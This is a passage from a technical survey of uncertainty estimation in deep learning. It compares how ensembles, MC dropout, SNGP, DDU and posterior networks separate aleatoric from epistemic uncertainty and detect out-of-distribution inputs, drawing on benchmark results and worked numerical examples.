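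Posterior networks avoid part of this problem. Because a density integrates to one, it can't be high everywhere, so the evidence has to fall off somewhere in the feature space. But NatPN's loss also rewards spread, and the size of its counts near the training data can still depend on the strength of that reward. Charpentier and colleagues found that too strong a reward did more harm on datasets with little label noise, where confident predictions were justified.

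## Tests of whether the two estimates are separate

A method has separated the two kinds of uncertainty only if each estimate responds to its own cause and not to the other's. When outcomes become noisier, the aleatoric estimate should rise and the epistemic estimate should stay level. When training data become scarcer, the epistemic estimate should rise and the aleatoric estimate should stay level. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, call responding to the right cause consistency and not responding to the wrong one orthogonality.

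Consistency alone does not show that the two estimates are separate. Predictive entropy rises both with noise and with a lack of data, so a method that reported it twice under different names would have two consistent estimates. Some inputs may be both noisy and rare in the training data, and even perfect estimates would then be correlated across inputs, so a test of orthogonality has to allow for this.

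### Changing one cause at a time

De Jong and colleagues vary the causes of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. In one test, they train networks on between 1% and 100% of a dataset and average both estimates over the same test inputs. In another, they keep all the training inputs but shuffle a growing share of the labels, which should raise only the aleatoric estimate.

Shuffling labels adds noise, but it also makes the labels less informative. The estimated frequency of a class has a standard error of 1 percentage point if 99 of 100 labels name that class, and 4.9 points if only 60 do. Even a perfect epistemic estimate based on variance should therefore rise with label noise. Mutual information should hardly change, because in a well-behaved model with two classes it depends mainly on the number of labels.

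The effect of training set size on the estimates depends on how long the networks train. De Jong and colleagues used more epochs for smaller training sets, so that all networks trained for a similar number of steps. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's aleatoric estimate then rose as they added data. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh found the opposite on the same dataset. When they went from 10% of the training images to all of them, a deep ensemble's aleatoric estimate fell from 0.235 to 0.084 and its epistemic estimate from 0.161 to 0.037.

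The length of training may explain the difference. A network can underestimate the noise if it memorises a small training set, or overestimate it if it trains too little. De Jong and colleagues saw overestimation on a toy problem, where networks trained on few examples for a fixed 100 epochs learned too simple a boundary.

Another test leaves one class out of the training set and measures how well each estimate detects that class. De Jong and colleagues expected a high AUROC from the epistemic estimate and about 50% from the aleatoric one. The table gives the results for deep ensembles with the entropy split.

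| Dataset | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 68.9% | 70.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| Wine (chemical measurements) | 98.1% | 95.2% |
| Brain signals | 52.3% | 52.2% |

The two estimates detected the missing class about equally well. De Jong and colleagues suspect that the networks map the missing class to the same features as familiar classes, and they left this test out of their overall score. But the 50% expected of the aleatoric estimate was probably too low, because most familiar images in such datasets are clear and have low entropy.

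### Nineteen methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Mucsányi and colleagues compared nineteen methods, including deep ensembles, MC dropout, SNGP, DUQ, DDU, the Mahalanobis score, and evidential and posterior networks. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and trained Wide ResNets from scratch on CIFAR-10. DUQ had memory and stability problems on ImageNet, so they tested it only on CIFAR-10.

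Twelve of the methods produce a second-order distribution, so the researchers could apply the entropy split. They calculated the rank correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates, which is 1 if both rank the test images in the same order. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 on CIFAR-10 for eleven of the twelve methods. A split based on a different decomposition of the loss gave similar results. Corrupting the ImageNet photographs, which should add epistemic uncertainty, lowered the correlations only slightly.

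The softmax function can produce much of this correlation by itself. Suppose an ensemble has two members, and their log-odds for one of two classes are always 0.5 above and 0.5 below their average.

| Average log-odds | Members | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% and 38% | 0.663 | 0.030 |
| 4.6 | 99.4% and 98.4% | 0.060 | 0.001 |

The members' log-odds differ by the same amount in both rows, but softmax compresses differences near 0% and 100%, so the epistemic estimate falls along with the aleatoric one. If the log-odds differed by this amount on every image, the two estimates would rank the images in the same order. Mucsányi and colleagues similarly suggest that the estimates behave alike because both come from the same set of class scores.

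A high correlation doesn't show which estimate is wrong, so the researchers also needed a reference for each kind of uncertainty. For aleatoric uncertainty, they used datasets in which several people had labelled each image. If eight of ten people label an image "cat" and two label it "fox", the entropy of the labels is 0.50 nats. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between this entropy and a method's best score was between 0.37 and 0.46 for almost all methods. A perfect correlation was impossible because many images had an entropy of zero.

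Human disagreement is also an imperfect measure of noise. De Jong and colleagues point out that people may disagree about the emotion on a face because the picture is ambiguous or because the relevant features are hard to find. If a better-trained observer could find them, the uncertainty would be epistemic.

For epistemic uncertainty, Mucsányi and colleagues tested whether a score could distinguish ordinary photographs from corrupted ones. They also tested the scores on other tasks. On ImageNet, no method did best on every task.

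| Task | Best methods | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Detect corrupted photographs | Mahalanobis score | Tuned on the same corruptions |
| Match human disagreement | No clear winner | Most methods performed similarly |
| Detect the network's own errors | Evidential and posterior networks | Lower classification accuracy |
| Give calibrated probabilities | Laplace approximation, temperature scaling | Both use held-out data |

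The Mahalanobis score no longer ranked first when the corruptions were one step more severe than those used for tuning. DDU did well on images from other datasets but was the worst at detecting corrupted photographs, with an AUROC of 67.5%. Results on small photographs also did not reliably predict results on large ones. On nine of the thirteen tasks, the rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less.

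The entropy split often did worse than simpler scores. On ImageNet, the aleatoric part was almost always better than the epistemic part at detecting corrupted photographs. Noise and blur can make a photograph more ambiguous as well as less familiar, so this isn't necessarily an error. But the epistemic part also predicted human disagreement on ordinary photographs notably well, which it shouldn't do if it excludes ambiguity.

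The most promising result came from combining two separate methods, the Mahalanobis score and the uncertainty of an ordinary softmax network. The Mahalanobis score had almost no correlation with human disagreement, and its rank correlation with the softmax uncertainty was only 0.15. This supports DDU's approach, which also takes its two estimates from different parts of the network. But low correlation alone doesn't show that the Mahalanobis score measures epistemic uncertainty, because a random number would also be uncorrelated with the softmax uncertainty.

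### The Uncertainty Disentanglement Error

De Jong and colleagues combine consistency and orthogonality in one number, the Uncertainty Disentanglement Error. Because they can't observe the true uncertainties, they use the network's error rate instead. They assume that it follows epistemic uncertainty when they vary the amount of data and aleatoric uncertainty when they vary the label noise. The score is

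$$\text{UDE}=\frac{|\rho_{a,\text{noise}}-1|+|\rho_{e,\text{data}}-1|+|\rho_{a,\text{data}}|+|\rho_{e,\text{noise}}|}{4},$$

where $\rho_{a,\text{data}}$, for example, is the correlation between the aleatoric estimate and the error rate as the amount of training data changes. The first two terms measure failures of consistency and the last two measure leakage from the wrong cause.

For an ensemble of ten networks on CIFAR-10, the correlations in the formula were 0.927, 0.958, −0.902 and 0.312, which give an error of 0.33. The paper's main comparison lists 0.415 for the same setup. Each estimate correlated strongly with its own cause, but the aleatoric estimate also correlated strongly with the amount of data.

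Perfect separation gives an error of 0. A method that reports total uncertainty as both estimates gets 0.5 if that total follows the error rate perfectly, because it passes both consistency tests and fails both orthogonality tests. A method with a perfect epistemic estimate that reports total uncertainty as its aleatoric estimate gets 0.25.

The next table gives the errors for four methods with the entropy split. DropConnect switches off individual weights instead of whole units, and Flipout samples the weights of the last layers from a learned distribution.

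| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Wine | Brain signals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.295 | 0.294 | 0.645 | 0.608 | 0.460 |
| DropConnect | 0.331 | 0.320 | 0.373 | 0.811 | 0.459 |
| Flipout | 0.312 | 0.354 | 0.337 | 0.448 | 0.363 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.454 | 0.531 | 0.434 |

Flipout has the lowest average in this comparison and deep ensembles don't come first on any dataset, although De Jong and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles with the entropy split are currently the best method. The ensembles' average of 0.434 is not far below the 0.5 that a method would get by reporting total uncertainty as both estimates. The choice of split made a clearer difference. In 15 of 16 combinations of method and dataset, the entropy split beat an alternative that predicts a variance for each class score.

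The strongest result for deep ensembles comes from ImageNet, where three networks trained from scratch had an error of 0.248. The epistemic estimate was nearly perfect by this measure, with a correlation with the error rate of 0.974 when the amount of data changed and an absolute correlation of only 0.015 when the label noise changed. The aleatoric estimate followed the label noise almost perfectly, but it also had an absolute correlation of 0.947 with the error rate when the amount of data changed. The overall error of 0.248 is therefore almost exactly what would result from combining a perfect epistemic estimate with total uncertainty as the aleatoric estimate.

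The ImageNet result comes from a single run with four training-set sizes and four noise levels, because a full test of a ten-member ensemble would require training 540 networks. With so few points, the correlation can be near zero even when the estimate changes a lot. For example, an estimate with values of 1, 2, 2 and 1 at four evenly spaced error rates has a correlation of zero with the error rate, although it doubles and then halves. The measure can also exaggerate leakage because correlation ignores the size of a change. An aleatoric estimate that rose only from 0.300 to 0.303 would count as leaking completely if it rose linearly with the error rate.

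On the same ImageNet networks, measuring disagreement by variance raised the leakage from label noise into the epistemic estimate from 0.015 to 0.635. Some of this leakage may reflect real epistemic uncertainty, since noisy labels make label frequencies harder to estimate. That doesn't explain why leakage was even higher with pairwise KL divergence, at 0.687, because this measure should behave like mutual information when the ensemble members nearly agree.

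Pretraining made separation worse when De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks on CIFAR-10 from the same ImageNet weights. The epistemic estimates were small, both leakage terms exceeded 0.9 and the overall error was 0.545. They suggest that pretraining may explain some of the differences between datasets in the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues. But pretraining can't be the main cause of the high correlations in that benchmark, because most were even higher on CIFAR-10, where Mucsányi and colleagues trained their networks from scratch.

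The Uncertainty Disentanglement Error also uses averages over a whole test set, while the correlations Mucsányi and colleagues found compare individual images. An ensemble's average epistemic estimate could respond correctly to more data even if its two estimates ranked the images almost identically. It could then help a user decide whether to enlarge the dataset, but not which images to send to an expert.

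### Medical images with several annotators

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) tested whether combining specialised models for each kind of uncertainty helps. They used lung scans, scans of throat tumours and photographs of the retina, in which four or five experts had outlined the relevant areas. They paired four aleatoric models with five epistemic options, which gave 19 valid combinations. The aleatoric models included ordinary softmax networks and diffusion models, which generate several possible outlines. The epistemic options included five-member ensembles, MC dropout and no epistemic model.

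Each kind of uncertainty had its own task. The epistemic estimate should be best at detecting unfamiliar images, the aleatoric estimate should best match disagreement among the experts, and total uncertainty should be best calibrated. For each task, the researchers compared the expected measure's performance $U_c$ with the performance $U_i$ of an alternative measure. When higher performance values are better, their score is

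$$\Delta=\frac{\arctan(U_c/U_i)-\pi/4}{\pi/4}.$$

If the epistemic estimate has an AUROC of 80% and the alternative has 70%, $\Delta$ is 0.085. It is zero when both perform equally well and negative when the alternative does better.

The expected measure performed best in most cases, and ensembles generally had the best performance and the most favourable scores. An ensemble of ordinary softmax networks had the best average performance rank on the throat and retina images, and an ensemble of diffusion models ranked first on the lung scans. More elaborate models of ambiguity were therefore often unnecessary.

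The score is weaker evidence of separation than it may seem, because it doesn't measure how strongly the estimates depend on each other. An epistemic estimate can beat an aleatoric one at detecting unfamiliar images while still responding to noise. Christensen and colleagues found signs of this dependence. When they didn't use ensembles, success at detecting unfamiliar images depended partly on the choice of aleatoric model, which shouldn't matter if the estimates are separate.

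In every combination that included an epistemic model, the average epistemic estimate was less than a fifth of the aleatoric one. Total uncertainty was therefore almost the same as aleatoric uncertainty, so using it could improve calibration only slightly. Multiplying the epistemic estimate by a constant before adding the two did not help.

### Rescaling the parts on held-out data

Two recent methods had more success with rescaling. For regression, CLEAR builds prediction intervals from an aleatoric width $a(x)$ and an epistemic width $e(x)$:

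$$\text{distance from prediction to interval edge}=\gamma_a\,a(x)+\gamma_e\,e(x).$$

In CLEAR, Azizi and colleagues multiply the aleatoric and epistemic widths by separate weights and add the results. They choose the ratio of the weights that best balances narrow intervals against missed outcomes, and the overall scale that gives the desired coverage. With an aleatoric width of 10, an epistemic width of 2 and weights of 1 and 3, the interval extends 16 units to each side. Across 17 datasets, CLEAR's intervals were on average about 28% and 17% narrower than those of two baselines that each calibrated only one type of uncertainty, with similar coverage.

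For classification, JUCAL adjusts the class scores of a trained ensemble. One constant divides all the scores, as in temperature scaling. Another multiplies each member's difference from the average score, so it has no effect where the members agree. Heiss and colleagues choose both constants to minimise log loss on held-out examples. Suppose two members give one of two classes log-odds of 2 and 0. Their probabilities are 88% and 50%, which average 69%. Doubling their distance from the mean gives log-odds of 3 and −1, and the average probability falls to 61%.

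Temperature scaling can't make this distinction, because it changes the confidence of predictions even where the members agree. On text classification tasks, JUCAL lowered log loss by up to 15% and shrank prediction sets, the lists of plausible classes for an input, by up to 20%. These gains suggest the members' disagreement contains useful information that the ordinary average doesn't weight correctly.

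Better calibration of the total doesn't show that each part is right, because held-out outcomes reveal only the combined error. Suppose the true aleatoric and epistemic parts are $A$ and $E$, but a method estimates them as $A+E/2$ and $E/2$. The total is right on every input and needs no rescaling, yet the aleatoric estimate includes half of the epistemic uncertainty. CLEAR also can't change the rank correlation between its two widths, since it multiplies each by a positive constant, which preserves the order of the inputs. JUCAL can change the correlation, but its loss doesn't reward separation.

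### Poor estimators or too few words

The high correlations between the estimates would be less worrying if the true uncertainties were equally correlated. Mucsányi and colleagues found that ambiguous images were rarer than clear ones in the ImageNet training data, so epistemic uncertainty should also be higher for them, and some correlation is unavoidable. They estimated its size by comparing human disagreement with each method's epistemic estimate, and got at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10.

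These values are only rough limits. They could be too high if noise leaks into the epistemic estimates, or too low if a few human labels per image measure ambiguity poorly. De Jong and colleagues are right that valid estimates must be correlated if the true uncertainties are, but they go too far in treating a high correlation as a sign of a good model. Independent errors make the estimates less correlated than the true uncertainties. If the true uncertainties have a correlation of 0.4 and each estimate has a correlation of 0.8 with its own target, the estimates would have a correlation of only $0.8\times0.4\times0.8$, or about 0.26, if their errors were independent. A correlation above 0.9 therefore requires either almost perfectly correlated true uncertainties or shared errors.

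In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues measured the true correlation between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated new outcomes from known random functions with known noise, which let them calculate how uncertain an ideal Bayesian learner would be after seeing the training data. The rank correlation between this learner's epistemic variance and the true noise averaged 0.42, close to the 0.36 between a deep ensemble's two estimates.

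This is much better than the results on ImageNet, but the task was regression, where a network has separate outputs for the mean and the variance, so softmax can't force the two estimates to fall together. A moderate correlation also doesn't mean the estimates are accurate. The methods with the least excess correlation were not the ones that best matched the true uncertainties.

How much correlation counts as excessive also depends on what epistemic uncertainty means. Suppose the ideal learner expects a house price of 300,000 dollars, with a standard deviation of 20,000. The network predicts 330,000, and the true expected price happens to be 325,000. In squared thousands of dollars, Wizgall and colleagues' three definitions give these values:

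| Definition of epistemic uncertainty | Value |
|---|---|
| Spread of what the ideal learner considers possible | $20^2=400$ |
| Expected excess error of this network, given the data | $20^2+30^2=1{,}300$ |
| Actual excess error of this network | $5^2=25$ |

The spread leaves out the network's own error, and the actual excess error can be small by luck. The researchers prefer the expected excess error, which includes error from both the limits of the data and the faults of the network. The next table compares the correlation between each method's two estimates with the true correlation under each definition. A positive difference means the estimates were too strongly correlated.

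| Method | Correlation of estimates | Difference, spread | Difference, expected error | Difference, actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 | +0.22 |
| SNGP with noise model | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 | +0.32 |
| MC dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 | +0.37 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 | +0.44 |

With the same outputs, the deep ensemble passes under one definition and fails under another. This supports Bickford Smith and colleagues' argument in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that contradictions in the literature come from using two terms for more than two quantities. They add that common entropy-based measures can be poor estimates of what researchers claim they measure. In a position paper on language-model agents, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) also find that popular definitions of the two terms contradict each other.

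Unclear definitions can explain why researchers disagree about a difference of 0.1 or 0.2, but probably not why two estimates rank nearly all images in the same order, since none of the three definitions makes epistemic uncertainty the same as noise. The correlations above 0.9 are better explained by the estimators, especially by their use of the same softmax outputs for both estimates.

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from a decision and its loss. For example, a hospital choosing between collecting 1,000 more scans and buying a sharper scanner could estimate how much each would reduce the loss from wrong diagnoses. It could test the first option by training on growing parts of its existing data and the second by rescanning some patients. The hospital could run both tests without deciding which part of its current uncertainty is epistemic.

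## How ensembles and single-network methods fail out of distribution

Inputs can be out of distribution in ways that call for different responses. Suppose a classifier trained on clear photographs of cats and dogs receives photographs of a cat in fog, a fox and a page of handwriting. The foggy photograph is a corrupted input whose label still applies. The fox belongs to a new class close to the known ones, and the handwriting is unrelated to the task.

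The network may still recognise the cat, so a good estimate should not flag every foggy photograph. Uncertainty should rise only as much as the error rate does. If the network classifies 70% of photographs correctly at a given thickness of fog, its average confidence on them should be 70%. Fog thick enough to hide the animal adds aleatoric uncertainty. If light fog causes errors only because the training set contained no foggy photographs, the added uncertainty is epistemic, and training on such photographs would remove it.

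Both available labels are wrong for the fox, so the network's accuracy on foxes is zero whatever it predicts, and no probabilities for "cat" and "dog" can be calibrated. Even a 50–50 split is misleading, because it is also the right forecast for a blurry animal that really is a cat or a dog. The network should give the fox a high epistemic score, separate from its prediction. The handwriting's score should be close to the maximum, because the training data contain nothing like it.

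A change in the relation between input and outcome is harder to catch. If a clinic changes its criteria for a diagnosis, new scans can look exactly like old ones but have different labels, so no score computed from the scan alone can reveal the change. Jiménez and colleagues count such changes as a form of distributional uncertainty, which they list as a source of epistemic uncertainty alongside bias, data sampling and random seeds.

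### Corrupted images and the case for ensembles

Deep ensembles owe much of their reputation to a benchmark of corrupted images. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared seven methods, including ensembles of ten networks, MC dropout and temperature scaling. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then made 80 corrupted versions of each test set by altering the images in 16 ways, such as adding blur or noise, at five levels of intensity.

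Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the corruption increased. The table gives the median and upper quartile of calibration error across the corrupted test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
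| MC dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

MC dropout was slightly better than the ensemble at the CIFAR-10 median, but the ensemble was clearly better on the hardest corruptions. The ensemble was also the most accurate method under corruption. Most of the benefit came from the first five members.

Temperature scaling, whose constant is fitted to clean data, worked well on clean images but much less well on heavily corrupted ones. Suppose the scaled network has 90% accuracy and 90% average confidence on clean images. If heavy blur lowers its accuracy to 50% but its confidence only to 70%, the same constant leaves it overconfident by 20 percentage points. Good calibration on familiar data is therefore little evidence of good calibration on other data.

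Ovadia and colleagues also tested whether the ensemble did better simply because it was larger. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its accuracy or calibration under medium and heavy corruption. This control is incomplete because the wider network had only about four times as many weights as the original, while the ensemble had ten times as many. Abe and colleagues later found that one wider network could match an ensemble of four on a milder shift.

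Ensembles didn't perform best on every test. On rotated and shifted MNIST digits, a variational Bayesian network did best, and most methods made confident predictions on NotMNIST's letters. In a test on advertising clicks that replaced a growing share of the categories in the data with random ones, the ensemble's median calibration error was 10.0%, about the same as the ordinary network's 9.7% and higher than MC dropout's 8.5%. Temperature scaling worsened the Brier score.

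In a harder test from the same study, the researchers trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and evaluated them on a mixture that included 60 other classes. Ensembles did best, but when they gave a probability of 90% or more, they were right less than 65% of the time. An ensemble can stay fairly well calibrated on corrupted photographs because one of its labels is still correct, but none of its labels is correct for bacteria from a new class, so every confident prediction about them is an error.

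### Why confidence can grow with distance

Many networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Consider what happens as an input moves along a straight line away from the data. At distance $t$, one unit might compute $\max(0,\,2-0.5t)$, which falls to zero at $t=4$ and stays there. Another might compute $\max(0,\,t-1)$, which keeps rising after $t=1$. Each unit eventually stays off or stays on, and from then on every class score is a linear function of distance:

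$$z_k(t)=a_k t+b_k.$$

Unless two classes share the highest slope, the gap between the top score and the others then grows without limit, so the top class's softmax probability approaches 100%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that this happens in almost every direction under mild conditions. Real images can't move along a line forever, because pixel values are bounded. But the result shows that nothing in the design of such a network makes its confidence fall with distance.

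An ensemble helps only if its members' scores point to different classes. Take again the cat cluster centred at (−2, 0) and the dog cluster at (2, 0), and suppose two members have learned these log-odds for "dog":

$$3x_1+0.1x_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2x_1-0.1x_2.$$

| Input | First member, "dog" | Second member, "dog" | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), centre of the dogs | 99.8% | 98.2% | 0.003 |
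| (50, 0) | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| (2, 50) | 100% | 27% | 0.365 |
| (0, 50) | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.653 |

The points (50, 0) and (0, 50) are both far from all the training data, but the ensemble members agree completely at (50, 0) and disagree almost as much as possible at (0, 50). Every member that fits the training data well has a positive weight on the horizontal coordinate, so all of them predict the same class with certainty at (50, 0). The data hardly constrain the small vertical weights, so these can differ between seeds and lead to conflicting predictions at (0, 50). The disagreement depends more on the direction of the input than on its distance.

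Adding members to the ensemble would help only in the vertical direction, because even a thousand members would agree at (50, 0). If the signs of the vertical weights were independent coin tosses, the weights of five members would all have the same sign about 6% of the time, and that chance would shrink with more members.

### Shortcuts that every member learns

Ensemble members can also agree on a wrong answer for inputs close to the training data. Suppose a training set has 1,000 dogs, of which 950 stand on grass, and 1,000 cats, of which 50 do. A rule that uses only the background is right 95% of the time on this set. If training finds this rule more easily than one based on the animal's shape, it will tend to find it from any starting point, because the link between grass and dogs comes from the data rather than the seed. Every member may then assign high probability to "dog" for a cat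 on a lawn.

This error is epistemic, since more photographs of cats on lawns would correct it, but the mutual information is close to zero. It is an example of the bias that Jiménez and colleagues describe, in which a low epistemic estimate coincides with a wrong prediction. The reward models in *Helping or Herding?* failed in a similar way when they all gave high scores to the same bad answers.

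### Disagreement or entropy?

Mutual information measures how much ensemble members disagree. If that disagreement captures epistemic uncertainty, mutual information should detect new classes better than predictive entropy, which also includes aleatoric uncertainty. Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested this in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* with five ResNet-50 networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes. They used nine sets of unfamiliar images, ranging from similar ImageNet classes to medical images and random noise.

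The table gives the AUROC and, in the last column, the miss rate, which is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. A random score would give a miss rate of 95%.

| Score | AUROC, all nine sets | AUROC, similar classes | AUROC, plants and animals | Miss rate, all nine sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, entropy | 86.0% | 78.2% | 89.6% | 62.1% |
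| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 88.2% | 79.7% | 91.1% | 58.0% |
| Ensemble, members' average entropy | 88.1% | 79.8% | 91.7% | 57.5% |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 83.5% | 77.9% | 82.0% | 78.8% |
| Ensemble, average energy | 90.2% | 77.6% | 92.4% | 43.4% |

Mutual information, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty, was worse at finding unfamiliar images than the entropy of a single network, which takes a fifth of the computation. It was also clearly worse than the members' average entropy, the ensemble's usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

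Xia and Bouganis explain this by the high entropy of the individual members on unfamiliar images. When each member spreads its probability widely, the members' predictions can't differ much. Suppose two members give a fox a 55% and a 40% chance of being a dog, and give an unusual but familiar dog 99% and 80%. The mutual information is 0.011 nats for the fox and 0.058 for the dog, which wrongly ranks the dog as less familiar. The predictive entropy is 0.692 nats for the fox and 0.336 for the dog, which correctly ranks the fox as less familiar.

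Disagreement added little even among images on which the members had the same average entropy, much as Abe and colleagues had found. But mutual information was the best score on ImageNet-O, whose images were selected to fool a standard classifier. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the members were individually more confident on these images and so could disagree more.

These results don't mean that disagreement is always the worse detector. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Mukhoti and colleagues, mutual information, which measures disagreement, was within a point of predictive entropy. Disagreement seems most useful for inputs that make single networks overconfident, but a user can't know in advance how many such inputs will appear.

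Xia and Bouganis offer a simpler reason why ensembles detect unfamiliar images better than single networks. Each member's entropy serves as an imperfect detector, and the members make different detection errors, so averaging cancels some of them. The same should hold for any score that works for one network. They tried energy, which is

$$-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

for class scores $z_k$. For a single network, it ranks inputs in the same order as the Dempster–Shafer score used with SNGP, since both depend only on the sum of the exponentials. Averaging energy over the members gave the best overall result, although it was the worst of the five scores on similar classes.

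### How distance and density fail

Deterministic methods can fail through feature collapse when a new class is close to a known one. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with about 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, hardly better than guessing.

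A distance can also miss a new class even when the features preserve the difference. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and foxes differ from dogs by 4 on just one of them. That feature alone would separate the two with an AUROC of 99.5%. But the squared distance from the centre of the dog class averages 100 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 14, and 116 for foxes. Random variation in the other 99 features obscures much of this difference, and the AUROC falls to about 77%.

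Li and colleagues measured how much this matters in four ImageNet classifiers. They projected the features onto their main directions of variation and kept the number of directions that worked best for each unfamiliar dataset. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. However, they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to choose the directions, and directions chosen for one dataset made detection worse on others.

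The opposite failure occurs when an input's features are far from those of the training data for a reason that doesn't affect its label. A network trained on daytime photographs may still recognise a road at dusk, but the lower light changes many of the road's features, so a density score can flag the correct prediction as uncertain. If a dark sky has features similar to a building's, it can fall in the dense region for buildings and get a low epistemic score along with the wrong label.

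### Detection and reliability under gradual shift

Postels and colleagues tested whether deterministic uncertainty scores remain useful as images change gradually. They call this calibration, but because most of the methods don't produce probabilities, they measured it with AUROC, which is how often a wrong prediction gets higher uncertainty than a correct one.

The experiments used corrupted CIFAR images at five levels of severity and a driving simulator in which the network had to assign a class to every pixel. The network trained on midday scenes and was tested on scenes from midday to just after sunset, with increasing rain. The table compares these results with ordinary detection by networks trained on CIFAR-10. DCU first trains the network to match altered copies of the same image and then, like DDU, fits a Gaussian to each class.

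| Method | Detecting SVHN | Detecting CIFAR-100 | Finding errors, corrupted CIFAR-10 | Finding errors, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | – | – | 78.2% | 85.4% |
| MC dropout | 88.5% | 82.0% | 86.6% | 84.3% |
| Deep ensemble | 93.7% | 75.8% | 85.0% | 86.3% |
| SNGP | 92.5% | 86.1% | 83.3% | 85.3% |
| DCU | 99.2% | 92.1% | 79.4% | – |
| DDU | 66.3% | 63.8% | 67.3% | 46.7% |

DCU shows most clearly that a score can separate two datasets well without indicating much about which predictions are wrong. It was by far the best detector, but it was hardly better than softmax entropy at finding errors on corrupted images. On CIFAR-100 it was slightly worse, at 75.0% against 76.2%.

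DDU did badly on both tests. In the simulator, it tended to assign lower uncertainty to its wrong predictions than to its correct ones, as could happen with the dark sky and the road. On SVHN it scored 66.3%, far below the 97.9% its designers reported for a Wide ResNet. Postels and colleagues used a different architecture and training procedure, so the density score seems to depend heavily on both.

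The test uses only the density, which is somewhat unfair to DDU. Many errors come from ambiguous pixels, such as those at the edge of an object, and DDU relies on its softmax entropy for these. But that can't explain a result below 50%, and wrong predictions in dense regions still pass the density check that users are advised to run first.

Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP is the only deterministic method that consistently beats softmax entropy at finding errors. SNGP did better on the corrupted photographs, but in the simulator it scored 85.3% to softmax entropy's 85.4%. They attribute its better results to its uncertainty coming from the predictive distribution. Position in feature space partly indicates whether a prediction is right, but it also reflects many things that don't affect the label.

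Stronger constraints on the features didn't reliably help when four methods were tested on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. Only the method that rebuilds the input from its features clearly improved with stronger regularisation. The methods with bi-Lipschitz constraints showed no such pattern.

A better prior may not fix these failures, even though the prior determines what a Gaussian process or posterior network predicts where it has no evidence. NatPN's results hardly depended on its prior, and Charpentier and colleagues found much the same for DUE when they changed the function that turns distance into correlation.

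The prior in a posterior network has little effect where the density is high. For example, a network with two classes might predict 80% for the first class before applying a prior of either one or ten imaginary observations per class. If the density at an input counts as 1,000 observations, the two priors give forecasts of 79.9% and 79.4%. If it counts as none, both give 50%. The prior makes a large difference only in between, where ten observations give 75% and 60%. If the feature extractor maps a fox to a region of feature space occupied by dogs, the density there is high, and neither prior can correct the mistake.

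### Whether detection is a different question

Li and colleagues call the use of ordinary classifiers to detect out-of-distribution inputs fundamentally flawed, and argue that better scores can't fix the problem. A feature distance measures how unusual an input's features are, and an uncertainty score measures how hard it is to choose among the known labels. Neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution than the training data.

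Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label fits, and classifiers are rightly less certain about them even though the classes are familiar. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty scores to distinguish these photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 60%. Across 14 classifiers, uncertainty scores computed from logits or probabilities missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

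Estimating the density of the inputs may not avoid the problem. Li and colleagues show that a more accurate density can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring inputs by their true density under the familiar curve gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving the model's curve far to the left makes it fit the familiar data very badly, but larger inputs then always rank as more unfamiliar, and the AUROC rises to 92.1%.

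The same pattern appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Gradually replacing the measured covariance of the features with a spherical one made the density fit in-distribution images less well but steadily improved out-of-distribution detection.

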